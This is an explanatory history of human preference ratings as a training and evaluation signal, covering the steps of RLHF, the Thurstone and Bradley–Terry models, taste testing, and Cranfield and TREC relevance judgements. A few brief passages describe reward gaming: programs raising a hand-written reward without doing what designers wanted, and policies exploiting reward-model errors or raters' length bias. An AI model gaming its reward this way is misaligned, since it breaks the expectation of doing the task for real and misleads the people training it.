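# Human preference ratings as a training and evaluation signal before reinforcement learning from human feedback had its name

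## What a preference rating is, and how one trains a language model today

A preference rating is a human judgement of the quality of an output, such as a page of search results, a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply. The judgement can be a score for one output or a choice between two. Companies and researchers have gathered such ratings for decades, mostly to compare finished systems. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the ratings have become better known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's judgements of what it writes.

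Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A summary or a tactful answer has no built-in score, and designers who write a reward by hand often find that the program raises the number without doing what they wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from people. Most of its parts are much older than chatbots. Psychologists were turning paired comparisons into scores in the 1920s, and search engines were learning from raters and clicks by the early 2000s.

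### Scores, comparisons and behaviour

An absolute rating judges one output on its own. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a typical five-point scale: 5 for a reply that is correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 for one that is acceptable but nothing special, and 1 for one that is wrong or useless. A thumbs-up button is an absolute rating with only two grades. Such ratings are easy to collect, but people use the same scale differently. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) examined the adequacy scores that several crowdworkers had given to each of 7,200 translated sentences. When a sentence's average score was 50, an individual rater could easily have given it anything from 20 to 80. Some raters may also score everything low.

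In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two outputs and says which is better. Raters do not need a common scale, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree that A beats B. However, a comparison does not show how good the winner is. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one. Comparison forms can look like scores because many have the rater mark a point on a line from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some use eight points so that no tie is possible. The number still describes the pair, and developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner.

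The evidence on whether comparisons or scores work better is mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. They found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) found that people judging translations were about as consistent on a five-point scale as on pairs. The five-point ratings, once standardised, were the most reliable and the easiest to learn from. The material probably matters, because few people have a settled idea of what a score of 3 means for a robot's hop, while a translation can be right or wrong on its own. The common practice is still to train with comparisons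 and keep scores as extra information.

Behaviour is a third source of preference data, though strictly speaking it is not a rating. A company infers what people liked from whether they click on a search result, stay on a page or come back the next day. The data costs almost nothing and comes from real users, but nobody asked them for an opinion, and they may click on a result merely because it was at the top. The line between behaviour and comparison is blurred, because users sometimes choose among several options for their own purposes. The image generator Midjourney shows its users several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that such companies fine-tune their models on which one the user selects.

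### Evaluation and training

Ratings can be used for evaluation or training. In evaluation, they help someone choose between finished versions of a product or model. For example, a manager might read the tally and release version B, but neither version changes. In training, an algorithm uses the ratings to change the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output.

A rater may not be able to tell whether a choice will be used to train a model or to compare models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a chat window at the AI company Anthropic that offered two replies and asked the person to pick the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic used the same window for both purposes. The paper calls the model comparisons A/B testing, but they were side-by-side tests, because one person saw both replies. In a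 live experiment, which web companies also call an A/B test, each user gets only one variant and the company compares what the users do. Chatbot makers today sometimes show ordinary users two replies, and whether the choice trains the next model or only helps to rank existing ones depends on the maker.

Human judgements can also serve a purpose between training and evaluation, which one might call tuning. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) chose their model's sampling settings mostly by human evaluation. This step changed how the system behaved without updating the model's parameters.

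The distinction matters because raters' quirks affect evaluation and training differently. Suppose raters favour long answers. In evaluation, that preference biases one decision, and a sceptical manager may notice. In training, an algorithm makes many thousands of small changes, each towards whatever the raters reward, including length. This happened in a 2020 OpenAI project on summaries, where the labellers (language-model researchers' term for raters) tended to prefer longer summaries and the models ended up writing the longest ones the rules allowed. Repeatedly choosing between variants has a similar effect, but it is slower and involves a person at each step.

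### The three steps of RLHF

The method starts with a language model that has already been trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and usually also on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is the policy, which chooses the actions, and its actions are the pieces of text it writes. Suppose someone asks it how to get red wine out of a white shirt.

The developer **collects comparisons** between answers. The policy writes two answers to the same question, which differ because it samples its words partly at random. Answer A is to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and soak the shirt in detergent. Answer B is three paragraphs on the chemistry of wine, followed by a suggestion to try a dry cleaner. A rater, following written guidelines, picks A. The developer stores the question, both answers and the choice, then does the same for thousands of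 other questions. This is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data supplier as costing about $500,000, and a typical one as lasting six weeks. The answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, since writing style differs between model families.

A **reward model** is a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Developers usually make it from a copy of the language model, changing the last layer so that it outputs a single number instead of a next word. Suppose a rater chose answer A over answer B, but the reward model at first scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula published in 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Here it gives A only a 38 per cent chance, so training adjusts the network to raise A's score relative to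 B's. After many such corrections the scores might be 1.5 and −0.5, which gives A an 88 per cent chance. Adding ten to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

The reward model can now score answers that no rater has seen, about coffee stains as well as wine, which is why developers build it. A policy needs far more practice than people have time to supervise. Christiano and colleagues judged direct human feedback prohibitively expensive as the reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the policy wrote a million summaries during reinforcement learning, about fifteen for every human comparison in the released dataset.

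**A reinforcement learning algorithm optimises the policy against the reward model.** The policy writes answers to a fresh batch of questions, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this step. When asked about a stain, the policy becomes more likely to produce advice that starts with blotting and less likely to produce a chemistry lecture.

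The reward model is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what people want, and it is trained on only a small and narrow sample of their choices. If this last step optimises the policy too far against it, the policy produces text that scores well but reads badly, and OpenAI found that its labellers eventually judged the summaries to be worse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the policy strays from the model it started as. For example, if an answer scores 1.5 and the policy is now twenty times as likely to write it as the starting model was, the penalty is the natural logarithm of twenty, about 3, times a weight that the developer sets. A weight of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.3 and a final score of 1.2. A larger weight keeps the policy closer to the starting model. After this step, the developer can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat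 the process.

Accounts of the method differ in how many steps they list, because some count preparing the starting model as a separate step. In 2026 the procedure is one part of what developers call post-training, which is everything they do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert divides post-training into imitation of good answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum. Direct preference optimisation (2023) simplifies preference fine-tuning by training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Some of the comparisons come from other AI systems, but their share in the leading models is not public.

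### How old the name is

The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" dates back to at least 2017. In June of that year, Christiano and colleagues wrote of "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" in a passage about other people's experiments. In July, Nguyen and colleagues opened their abstract by calling machine translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". OpenAI used the phrase in September 2020 to introduce its work on summaries. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the name as a late alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning" and credit it to an Anthropic paper from 2021 and two OpenAI publications from 2022.

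Neither 2017 phrase referred to the three steps. Nguyen and colleagues used "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to describe a translator that takes a user's star rating directly as its reward, with no model of the rater, and they simulated the ratings. Christiano and colleagues built the full loop, with comparisons, a reward model and a policy, but used "human preferences" in their title instead.

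For several years researchers used different names for training on human feedback. Kreutzer and colleagues wrote "human bandit feedback" in 2018, where "bandit" is the technical word for a learner that sees a score only for the output it tried. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a section on "reinforcement learning from human reward". In September 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI still wrote "from human preferences". The earliest known use of the abbreviation RLHF is in Askell and colleagues, in December 2021, though an earlier one may well turn up. Even in November 2022, the text of *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced the term with the words "sometimes called". The name stuck after ChatGPT came out that same month with an announcement that named RLHF as the training method.

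The method is older than any of these labels, so searching for "RLHF" misses most of its origins. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone published in 2009, learned to predict a human trainer's reward and, according to UT Austin, chose the action it expected to please the trainer most. It therefore already had a reward model and a policy that acted on it. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier system, Cobot, as the first software agent to learn from human reward and punishment.

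### How to tell inheritance from coincidence

Two methods can look alike without one being derived from the other. Fitting scores to comparisons is a natural idea, and people in different fields may have had it independently. Claims about where RLHF came from therefore need to be tested.

The best evidence of influence is a citation. Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach to reward modelling came from earlier work on learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that fits a scoring function to rank better items above worse ones. They add that others had applied it to search results, using both explicit judgements and clicks. This connects a founding paper of language-model RLHF to web search. The wording of a citation matters, however. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a debt when they say that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper. When they compare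 their rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players, they do so to explain the idea to readers, and may have borrowed nothing from chess. Authors also tend to add some references after the work is done.

Shared people or firms are weaker evidence, but they can point to knowledge that was passed on without a citation, such as how to write guidelines that raters can follow. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, the 2020 paper on summaries and Anthropic's 2021 paper, so it would be strange to treat the three as independent. A shared employer is weaker evidence than a shared author, because a large company can have a search team and an AI laboratory that never speak to each other.

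If two pieces of work use the same mathematics but no citation or person connects them, it is safer to assume that people reached it separately. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Any such assumption is provisional, because people also pick up ideas from talks, colleagues and half-remembered papers without leaving a trace in print.

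## Turning comparisons into scores, 1927 to the 1960s

Psychologists found a way to estimate how much better one handwriting sample is than another, even when judges only say which of the two is better. The method relies on judges being inconsistent. If they pick sample A over sample B in 99 comparisons out of 100, A is probably much better, but if they pick it in only 55, the two are close. Given a theory of why judges are inconsistent, psychologists can therefore use the share of choices to estimate the size of the difference.

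### Thurstone's noisy impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the University of Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a theory of how people compare two specimens. He supposed that the strength of the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the specimen's score, and its spread shows how ambiguous the specimen is. People pick whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment, so they sometimes pick the one with the lower score.

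The law gives the distance between two scores, S:

S_A − S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here x is the share of choices for A, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 75 per cent becomes 0.67 and 99 per cent becomes 2.33. The two σ's are the spreads of the impressions, and r is the correlation between the impressions. It is positive if, for example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens.

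The law in this form has more unknowns than data, because every pair could have its own r. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, most of them simpler than the one before. In Case V, the simplest, all spreads are equal and r is zero, so the distance is 1.41 times x. If A wins 75 per cent of the time, it is 0.95 units above B, where a unit is the spread of one specimen's impressions. Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse work.

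The theory applies most naturally to one person who judges the same pairs many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges each pair once, which is closer to how companies now collect ratings. He thought this was safe as long as the group was "not split in some curious way" over particular features of the items being compared. He also applied the theory to qualities with no physical measure, such as the seriousness of criminal offences.

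### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula in most reward models came from food research. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry studied taste testing at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station, partly under contract to the federal Bureau of Agricultural Economics. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) noted that tasters use the same scoring scale differently. He also quoted two food technologists who called a numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because two samples with very different scores were scored closer together once a better third sample was added. Reference samples with fixed scores help, but tasters tire quickly, and every reference sample takes the place of a product. In a paired comparison, the taster tries only two samples and has to remember the first only briefly.

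Bradley and Terry gave each product a positive number, its worth (w). The chance that a taster picks product i over product j is i's share of their combined worth:

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Dividing top and bottom by w_i gives 1 / (1 + w_j/w_i). If each product's score s is the natural logarithm of its worth, the ratio w_j/w_i equals e^−(s_i − s_j), and the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

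This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equivalently, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds.

If A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, above B's. If a third item, C, loses to B in 20 of 30 comparisons, the odds are 2 to 1, so B's score is ln 2, or about 0.69, above C's. Nobody has compared A with C, but the two gaps add up to 1.79, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C about 86 per cent of the time.

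Thurstone's Case V predicts almost the same figure, 87 per cent. Bradley showed in 1953 that the two models differ only in the shape of the noise. Replacing Thurstone's bell curve with a very similar curve, the squared hyperbolic secant, produces the Bradley–Terry formula. He credited the statistician R. A. Fisher with suggesting the substitution. The choice between the models rarely matters in practice, but Bradley–Terry has been easier to extend.

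Real data seldom fit a set of scores exactly. If people then compared A with C and A won 30 times out of 40 instead of the predicted 34, no set of three scores would reproduce all the results. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Under this model, these are the scores at which each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Developers also use maximum likelihood to train reward models.

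### Chess and the theory of choice

Several people arrived at the formula separately. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, wrote that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seemed to have been first, in a 1929 paper on chess tournaments, and that Ford proposed it independently in 1957. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the choice axiom, which is roughly the principle that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what other options are available. If that holds, each option has a fixed worth and people choose it in proportion to that worth.

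*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that Christiano and colleagues, in their 2017 work on RLHF, justified the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case of the choice rule associated with the psychologists Luce and Roger Shepard. This suggests that RLHF drew on the psychology of choice.

Chess players' Elo ratings are named after Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. In the version most used today, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the lead of 1.10 in the example above is about 191 Elo points. Officials update the ratings after each game by comparing the result with the prediction. If the largest possible adjustment is 20 points and A loses when expected to win 75 per cent of the time, A's rating drops by 15. RankNet, a search-ranking method from 2005, used the same logistic formula, and chatbot leaderboards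 use it today.

### Pork, coffee and telephones

Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper included a small test of roast pork from pigs fed three diets, which a statistics package's documentation lists as corn, corn with a peanut supplement, and corn with a large peanut supplement (*Pork Tasting Data*, 2025). Two judges compared each pair of diets five times, so each diet could win up to ten times per judge. One judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the other chose them 7, 5 and 3 times.

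The judges' combined totals for the diets were 8, 12 and 10, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. A separate test found that the judges disagreed by more than chance would readily explain. The experiment was tiny, but it is a good example of the split group that Thurstone had warned about. Bradley and Terry could detect the split because they had kept each judge's choices separate.

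A taste test that Otto Dykstra published in 1960 shows the model at work on a larger scale. It compared four variations of one product, and nobody tasted products 3 and 4 against each other. Bradley's 1982 chapter fits the model to the results:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first product | Wins predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 140 | 28 | 24.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 54 | 15 | 17.3 |
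| 1 and 4 | 57 | 23 | 24.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
| 2 and 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | none | 62 per cent |

The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so product 2 is the clear favourite. Counting wins would have understated product 1, which won only 26 per cent of its comparisons, against 39 per cent for product 4, but more than half of product 1's comparisons were with the favourite. The model gives product 1 a 43 per cent chance of being preferred to product 4. It can make a prediction for products 3 and 4 because both were compared with products 1 and 2. If the products had fallen into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data could not have shown how the worths in one group related to those in the other.

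Food companies and agricultural researchers also had to decide whose choices to count. In a 1953 paper, Bradley recommended using three to ten trained judges to detect whether two samples differ. Researchers often picked such judges with triangle tests, in which a candidate tries to find the odd sample out of three. To learn what consumers prefer, Bradley wanted a large, untrained panel that represented the market. A panel good at noticing differences may therefore be a poor guide to which product people will like. Makers of search engines and chatbots later faced the same choice between trained raters and ordinary users.

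By the 1970s researchers were using comparisons to study design choices as well as finished products. One coffee test varied brew strength, roast colour and brand, with two options for each. This gave eight coffees and 28 pairs, and the researchers collected 26 judgements on every pair. They could then estimate how much each factor mattered, and whether the best roast depended on the brand.

Sound posed a similar problem to taste, since a meter reading does not settle how good speech sounds to a listener. Telephone engineers mostly used absolute ratings, in which listeners graded a connection on a short scale, typically from bad to excellent. The average grade became known as the mean opinion score. In the 1960s, some audiologists tried paired comparisons for hearing aids, asking people to listen to speech through two aids and choose between them.

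### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model puts every item on one scale and treats each choice as an independent draw. It also has no input for how strongly people feel. The gap between two scores depends only on how often people choose one item over the other, so 30 mild preferences for A and 10 for B give the same gap, 1.10, as they would if all 40 were strong. If forty people all slightly prefer A, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Bradley had this problem in 1953, when a product that won every comparison received all the worth and the others received zero, and he had to refit the others separately.

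Statisticians fixed some of the smaller problems with the Bradley-Terry model. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended it to handle ties by adding a threshold for the smallest difference between two samples that a taster can detect. Later versions included an advantage for whichever sample was tasted first.

The assumption of a single scale is harder to fix. Suppose a rater judges chatbot replies on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever of two replies is better on at least two of these qualities. From best to worst, three replies rank A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on brevity; and B, C, A on warmth. The rater will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can represent these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

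Statisticians knew about such cycles by about 1940, when Kendall and Babington Smith used "circular triads" to measure a judge's consistency. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for them as the example, that different attributes decide different comparisons. In his work with food, Bradley similarly found that the model usually fitted well, and that when it did not, one or more products often had a characteristic the others lacked.

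The formula can also fail in less obvious ways than a cycle. In the earlier example, odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C require odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. If the true odds are 3 to 1, the formula is wrong even though everyone may agree on the order. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when the formula is wrong, training finds the Bradley–Terry model that best predicts the choices. That model can still summarise the data poorly. If each of the three replies beats the next one in the cycle two times out of three, the model gives them equal scores and predicts even odds for every pair.

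*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, the General Preference Model, which can represent cyclic preferences because it scores pairs of replies instead of single ones. The drawback is that each reply no longer has its own score for a policy to maximise.

Pooled pairwise comparisons can also hide how raters disagree. If half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, so pooled comparisons cannot distinguish these two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that identifying such hidden groups takes rankings of three or more replies.

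### Whether reward models need it

Dykstra had 372 comparisons of four products, but in a reward model's training data each answer usually appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues point out that this is far too few to estimate a separate score for every answer, and such scores couldn't be used to rate new answers anyway. The solution dates from 1973, when Springall calculated an item's score as a weighted sum of its features, much as an analyst might rate a new sports team from its players and budget. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Sun and colleagues proved that such a network's score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, under certain conditions, including that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

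They also argue that the formula is unnecessary, because a developer picking the best of several answers needs only scores that put them in the right order. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer at a time, whether it won its comparison. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

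These results have two limitations. An existing reward model replaced the human raters, with errors added artificially, and the test involved choosing the best of 500 answers rather than training a policy. The second limitation matters because reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score keeps the order the same but halves the relative weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

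Other researchers have kept the formula and added to it. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained reward models jointly on comparisons and on scores for several qualities. Trained this way, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline ten times its size.

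## Relevance judgements and the first retrieval systems that learned from them, 1957 to 1998

A relevance judgement is a person's decision on how well a document answers a query. It does not depend on which search system found the document, so researchers could collect judgements once and reuse them to score systems built years later. A taste panel, by contrast, has to start again whenever a manufacturer changes the recipe. By the late 1960s, researchers were also using relevance judgements to improve the searches themselves.

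### The Cranfield experiments

After the Second World War, governments released large numbers of secret technical reports, and librarians disagreed about how to index them. Some favoured established subject headings and classification schemes, while others favoured Uniterm, an American system that labelled each report with single words for searchers to combine. In the early 1950s two groups with rival systems tried to settle the matter by indexing the same 15,000 documents and searching them for answers to 98 requests. Each group then judged the results separately. One counted 2,200 documents as relevant and the other 1,998, with little overlap. The test collapsed after the groups considered each other's choices and still agreed on only 30.9 per cent, according to *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008).

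Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, designed his own test to avoid that argument. With a grant from the US National Science Foundation in 1957, his team indexed 18,000 aeronautics papers in four ways, including Uniterm, and tested each system with 1,200 questions. Each question was written from one paper in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. The four systems succeeded 74 to 82 per cent of the time, with Uniterm slightly ahead. The design needed almost no judgement of relevance, but it was artificial, since people seldom search for a document they already have.

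*The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* (Cleverdon, 1991) describes the follow-up, Cranfield 2, in which human judgement was central. Cleverdon wrote to about 200 researchers who had recently published papers. He asked them to state the problem behind each paper as a question and to rate the works they had cited, from 1 to 5, for relevance to that question. The cited works became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months checking the documents against 279 questions, about 390,000 pairs in all, and sent any that seemed relevant to the question's author for a final decision. With the documents, questions and judgements fixed, Cleverdon could change the indexing method alone and see the effect.

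He measured recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of the found documents that are relevant. When a search accepted any document that shared one word with the question, recall was 95 per cent but precision was below 1 per cent. Requiring four shared words raised precision to 7.6 per cent and cut recall to 38 per cent.

Cleverdon compared 29 indexing methods in this way. The best used single words from the documents and merged variants of the same word. Methods that used a controlled thesaurus came in the middle, and most that used phrases came near the bottom. He wrote that nobody had thought such a result "remotely possible". Librarians had been building elaborate vocabularies on the opposite assumption, and they would have had little reason to doubt it without judgements from people outside the dispute.

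Several other researchers copied the collection, including Gerard Salton's group at Cornell University. But relevance was only a proxy for what searchers wanted. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes early critics who pointed out that a document can be on topic but useless because it is out of date, unreliable or a repeat of one the searcher has just read. For decades, most test collections did not account for these problems.

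### Pooling at TREC

Judging every document against every question worked for 1,400 documents, but by the mid-1970s commercial systems were searching hundreds of thousands. At their original pace, the six Cranfield students would have needed about 16 years to check 500,000 documents against 50 questions. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling, in which people judge only the documents found by a varied set of searches.

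The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the idea on a large scale in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in November 1992. Each year NIST gave research groups a collection of documents and 50 topics, or descriptions of what a searcher wanted. Each group ran its own system and sent back a ranked list of documents for every topic. For each topic, NIST merged the top of every list, typically the first 100 documents, into a pool without duplicates. An assessor, the retrieval researchers' term for a rater, then judged every document in the pool. If 30 systems each contribute 100 documents to a topic, the assessor has at most 3,000 to read, and usually far fewer because the systems find many of the same ones.

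NIST counted every document outside the pool as not relevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that all the others missed. According to a 2020 presentation at CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, pooled collections have proved fair to later systems, but the method becomes biased as collections grow. Documents that use the topic's own words fill the top 100 places, so assessors never see relevant documents with different wording.

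### How much disagreement matters

TREC normally had one assessor judge each topic. This kept a topic's judgements consistent, but it also meant that the results might depend on who the assessor was. In a 1967 experiment that Saracevic reviews, 153 judges rated 16 documents on diabetes, and agreement within the groups of librarians, doctors, students and scientists ranged from 40 to 58 per cent. Sanderson reports that the groups in this experiment agreed almost perfectly on the relative ranking of the documents, a finding that few researchers followed up at the time.

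In 1968, Michael Lesk and Salton produced the first evidence that disagreement between judges does little harm to comparisons of systems. They had two people judge the documents for each of 48 queries. The two agreed only about 30 per cent of the time, yet three search methods came out in the same order whichever judgements Lesk and Salton used. Most of the disagreement was over documents low in the rankings. Cleverdon got a similar result when he had three new experts judge documents for 42 of the Cranfield questions.

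Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested the point at TREC's scale. For each of 48 topics from TREC's fourth year, two more assessors judged a sample of the documents the original assessor had seen. She measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents both assessors called relevant divided by the number at least one did. If two assessors each choose 60 documents and have 40 in common, the overlap is 40 out of 80, or 0.5. The overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.42 to 0.49, so the typical pair agreed on less than half of the documents that either considered relevant.

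Voorhees then built many alternative sets of judgements by picking one of the three assessors for each topic, and ranked the TREC systems by each set. She compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. NIST gives the average as 0.938, which means that about 3 per cent of pairs of systems changed places. With 30 systems, that would be about 13 swaps among 435 pairs, probably between systems with similar scores.

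The scores changed with the assessor. A strict assessor can lower every system's score without changing the ranking, and one assessor's odd decisions on a topic have little effect on an average over 48 topics. This supports using inconsistent raters to choose between system variants, but it is weaker support for training on their judgements, because the TREC systems had not learned from the people who scored them and so had not picked up the assessors' quirks.

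### Rocchio's formula

Salton's search system, SMART, represented each document and query as a vector, or list of numbers, with one number for the weight of each word. To score a document, it could multiply the document's weight for each word by the query's weight and add up the results. In the 1960s Joseph Rocchio used this representation to let a searcher's judgements improve the query, a technique known as relevance feedback. The searcher looks at some results and marks them as relevant or not, and the system calculates a new query:

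new query = α × old query + β × average of the relevant documents − γ × average of the non-relevant documents

The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Suppose a searcher interested in mercury poisoning types only "mercury", and the system tracks three words: *mercury*, *orbit* and *poisoning*. The old query is (1, 0, 0). The searcher marks documents A and B as relevant and C, about the planet, as not relevant. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the new query is

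(1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (1.5, 0, 2) − 0.25 × (2, 2, 0) = (1.25, −0.5, 1)

| Document | Word weights | Judgement | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 2) | relevant | 1 | 3.25 |
| B | (2, 0, 2) | relevant | 2 | 4.5 |
| C | (2, 2, 0) | not relevant | 2 | 1.5 |
| D | (1, 0, 1) | none | 1 | 2.25 |
| E | (2, 1, 0) | none | 2 | 2 |

The searcher never judged D or E, but D now ranks above E because it mentions poisoning. *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm*, part of an online textbook, credits SMART with making the technique popular around 1970.

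Like a reward model, the new query scores documents that nobody has judged. However, it is useful only for that one search, whereas a reward model applies what it learned from one question to others. Rocchio's formula also makes the same adjustment whether the old ranking was terrible or already correct.

Groups at TREC also trained their systems on the assessors' judgements. Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)* describes a "routing" task in which groups trained their systems on documents already known to be relevant to a topic, then searched for new relevant documents.

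### A scoring function for any query

Norbert Fuhr, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wanted one function that would work for every query. He later called this approach description-related learning (*Probabilistic Models in Information Retrieval*, 1992), because the system learns from descriptions of queries and documents instead of learning about particular ones. The version he tested in *Optimum Polynomial Retrieval Functions* (1989) described each pair of query and document with 13 numbers, including the number of index terms they shared, the highest weight among those terms, and whether the query was about nuclear physics.

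The function multiplied these numbers, and some of their squares and products, by coefficients and added the results. Fuhr found the coefficients by least-squares regression. The target was 1 if a person had judged a document relevant and 0 otherwise, and the regression chose the coefficients with the smallest average squared error. The output estimated the probability that a person would judge the document relevant. Fuhr thought each coefficient needed 50 to 100 judgements, which ruled out a separate function for each query.

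Fuhr trained the function on 2,822 judged pairs from 82 queries and tested it on other queries. It ranked documents about as well as the cosine measure, a standard formula for vector similarity that needs no training. Fuhr blamed this partly on the small number of queries, because even thousands of judgements on 82 queries give little information about how queries differ. Using finer grades of relevance instead of a plain yes or no barely changed the results.

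One of Fuhr's experiments exposed a problem with predicting absolute ratings. When he gave the function the share of each query's documents that were relevant as an extra input, its probability estimates improved across the whole set, but its ranking of the documents for each query got worse. A function can reduce its squared error by predicting higher ratings for queries with many relevant documents and lower ratings for queries with few, but this doesn't help it order the documents for any one query. Reward models that learn from pairs of answers to the same question avoid the problem because their training depends only on the difference between the two scores.

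Of the early systems, Fuhr's function comes closest to a reward model, since it learned from human judgements and then predicted them for new queries and documents. However, people had to choose its 13 inputs, while a reward model takes the text itself as input. Fuhr also used the function only to sort existing documents, so overrating a document only moved it up the list. In RLHF, a policy can write any amount of new text that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

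### Learning from preferences

In 1988 S. K. M. Wong, Y. Y. Yao and Peter Bollmann replaced absolute judgements with preferences between documents. They looked for a query vector that gave the preferred document in every pair the higher score, and called the resulting order an acceptable ranking. Wong and Yao developed the method further in *Query formulation in linear retrieval models* (1990).

Wong and Yao found the vector by gradient descent, a procedure that makes repeated small corrections. The simplest version finds a pair of documents in the wrong order, subtracts the other document from the preferred one, and adds the result to the query. In the mercury example, the old query (1, 0, 0) scores A at 1 and C at 2, although the searcher prefers A. A minus C is (−1, −2, 2), so the query becomes (0, −2, 2), which scores A at 4 and C at −4. Wong and Yao showed that Rocchio's method is a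 special case of theirs. The arithmetic makes this plausible, because the average relevant document minus the average non-relevant one equals the average difference over all such pairs.

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns in much the same way, by raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's. The important difference is that its correction shrinks as the preferred answer's predicted chance of winning rises. If that chance is 38 per cent, the correction is proportional to the remaining 62 per cent, and if it is 88 per cent, the correction is proportional to the remaining 12 per cent. The simple form of Wong and Yao's procedure instead makes a full correction when a pair is in the wrong order and none when the order is right.

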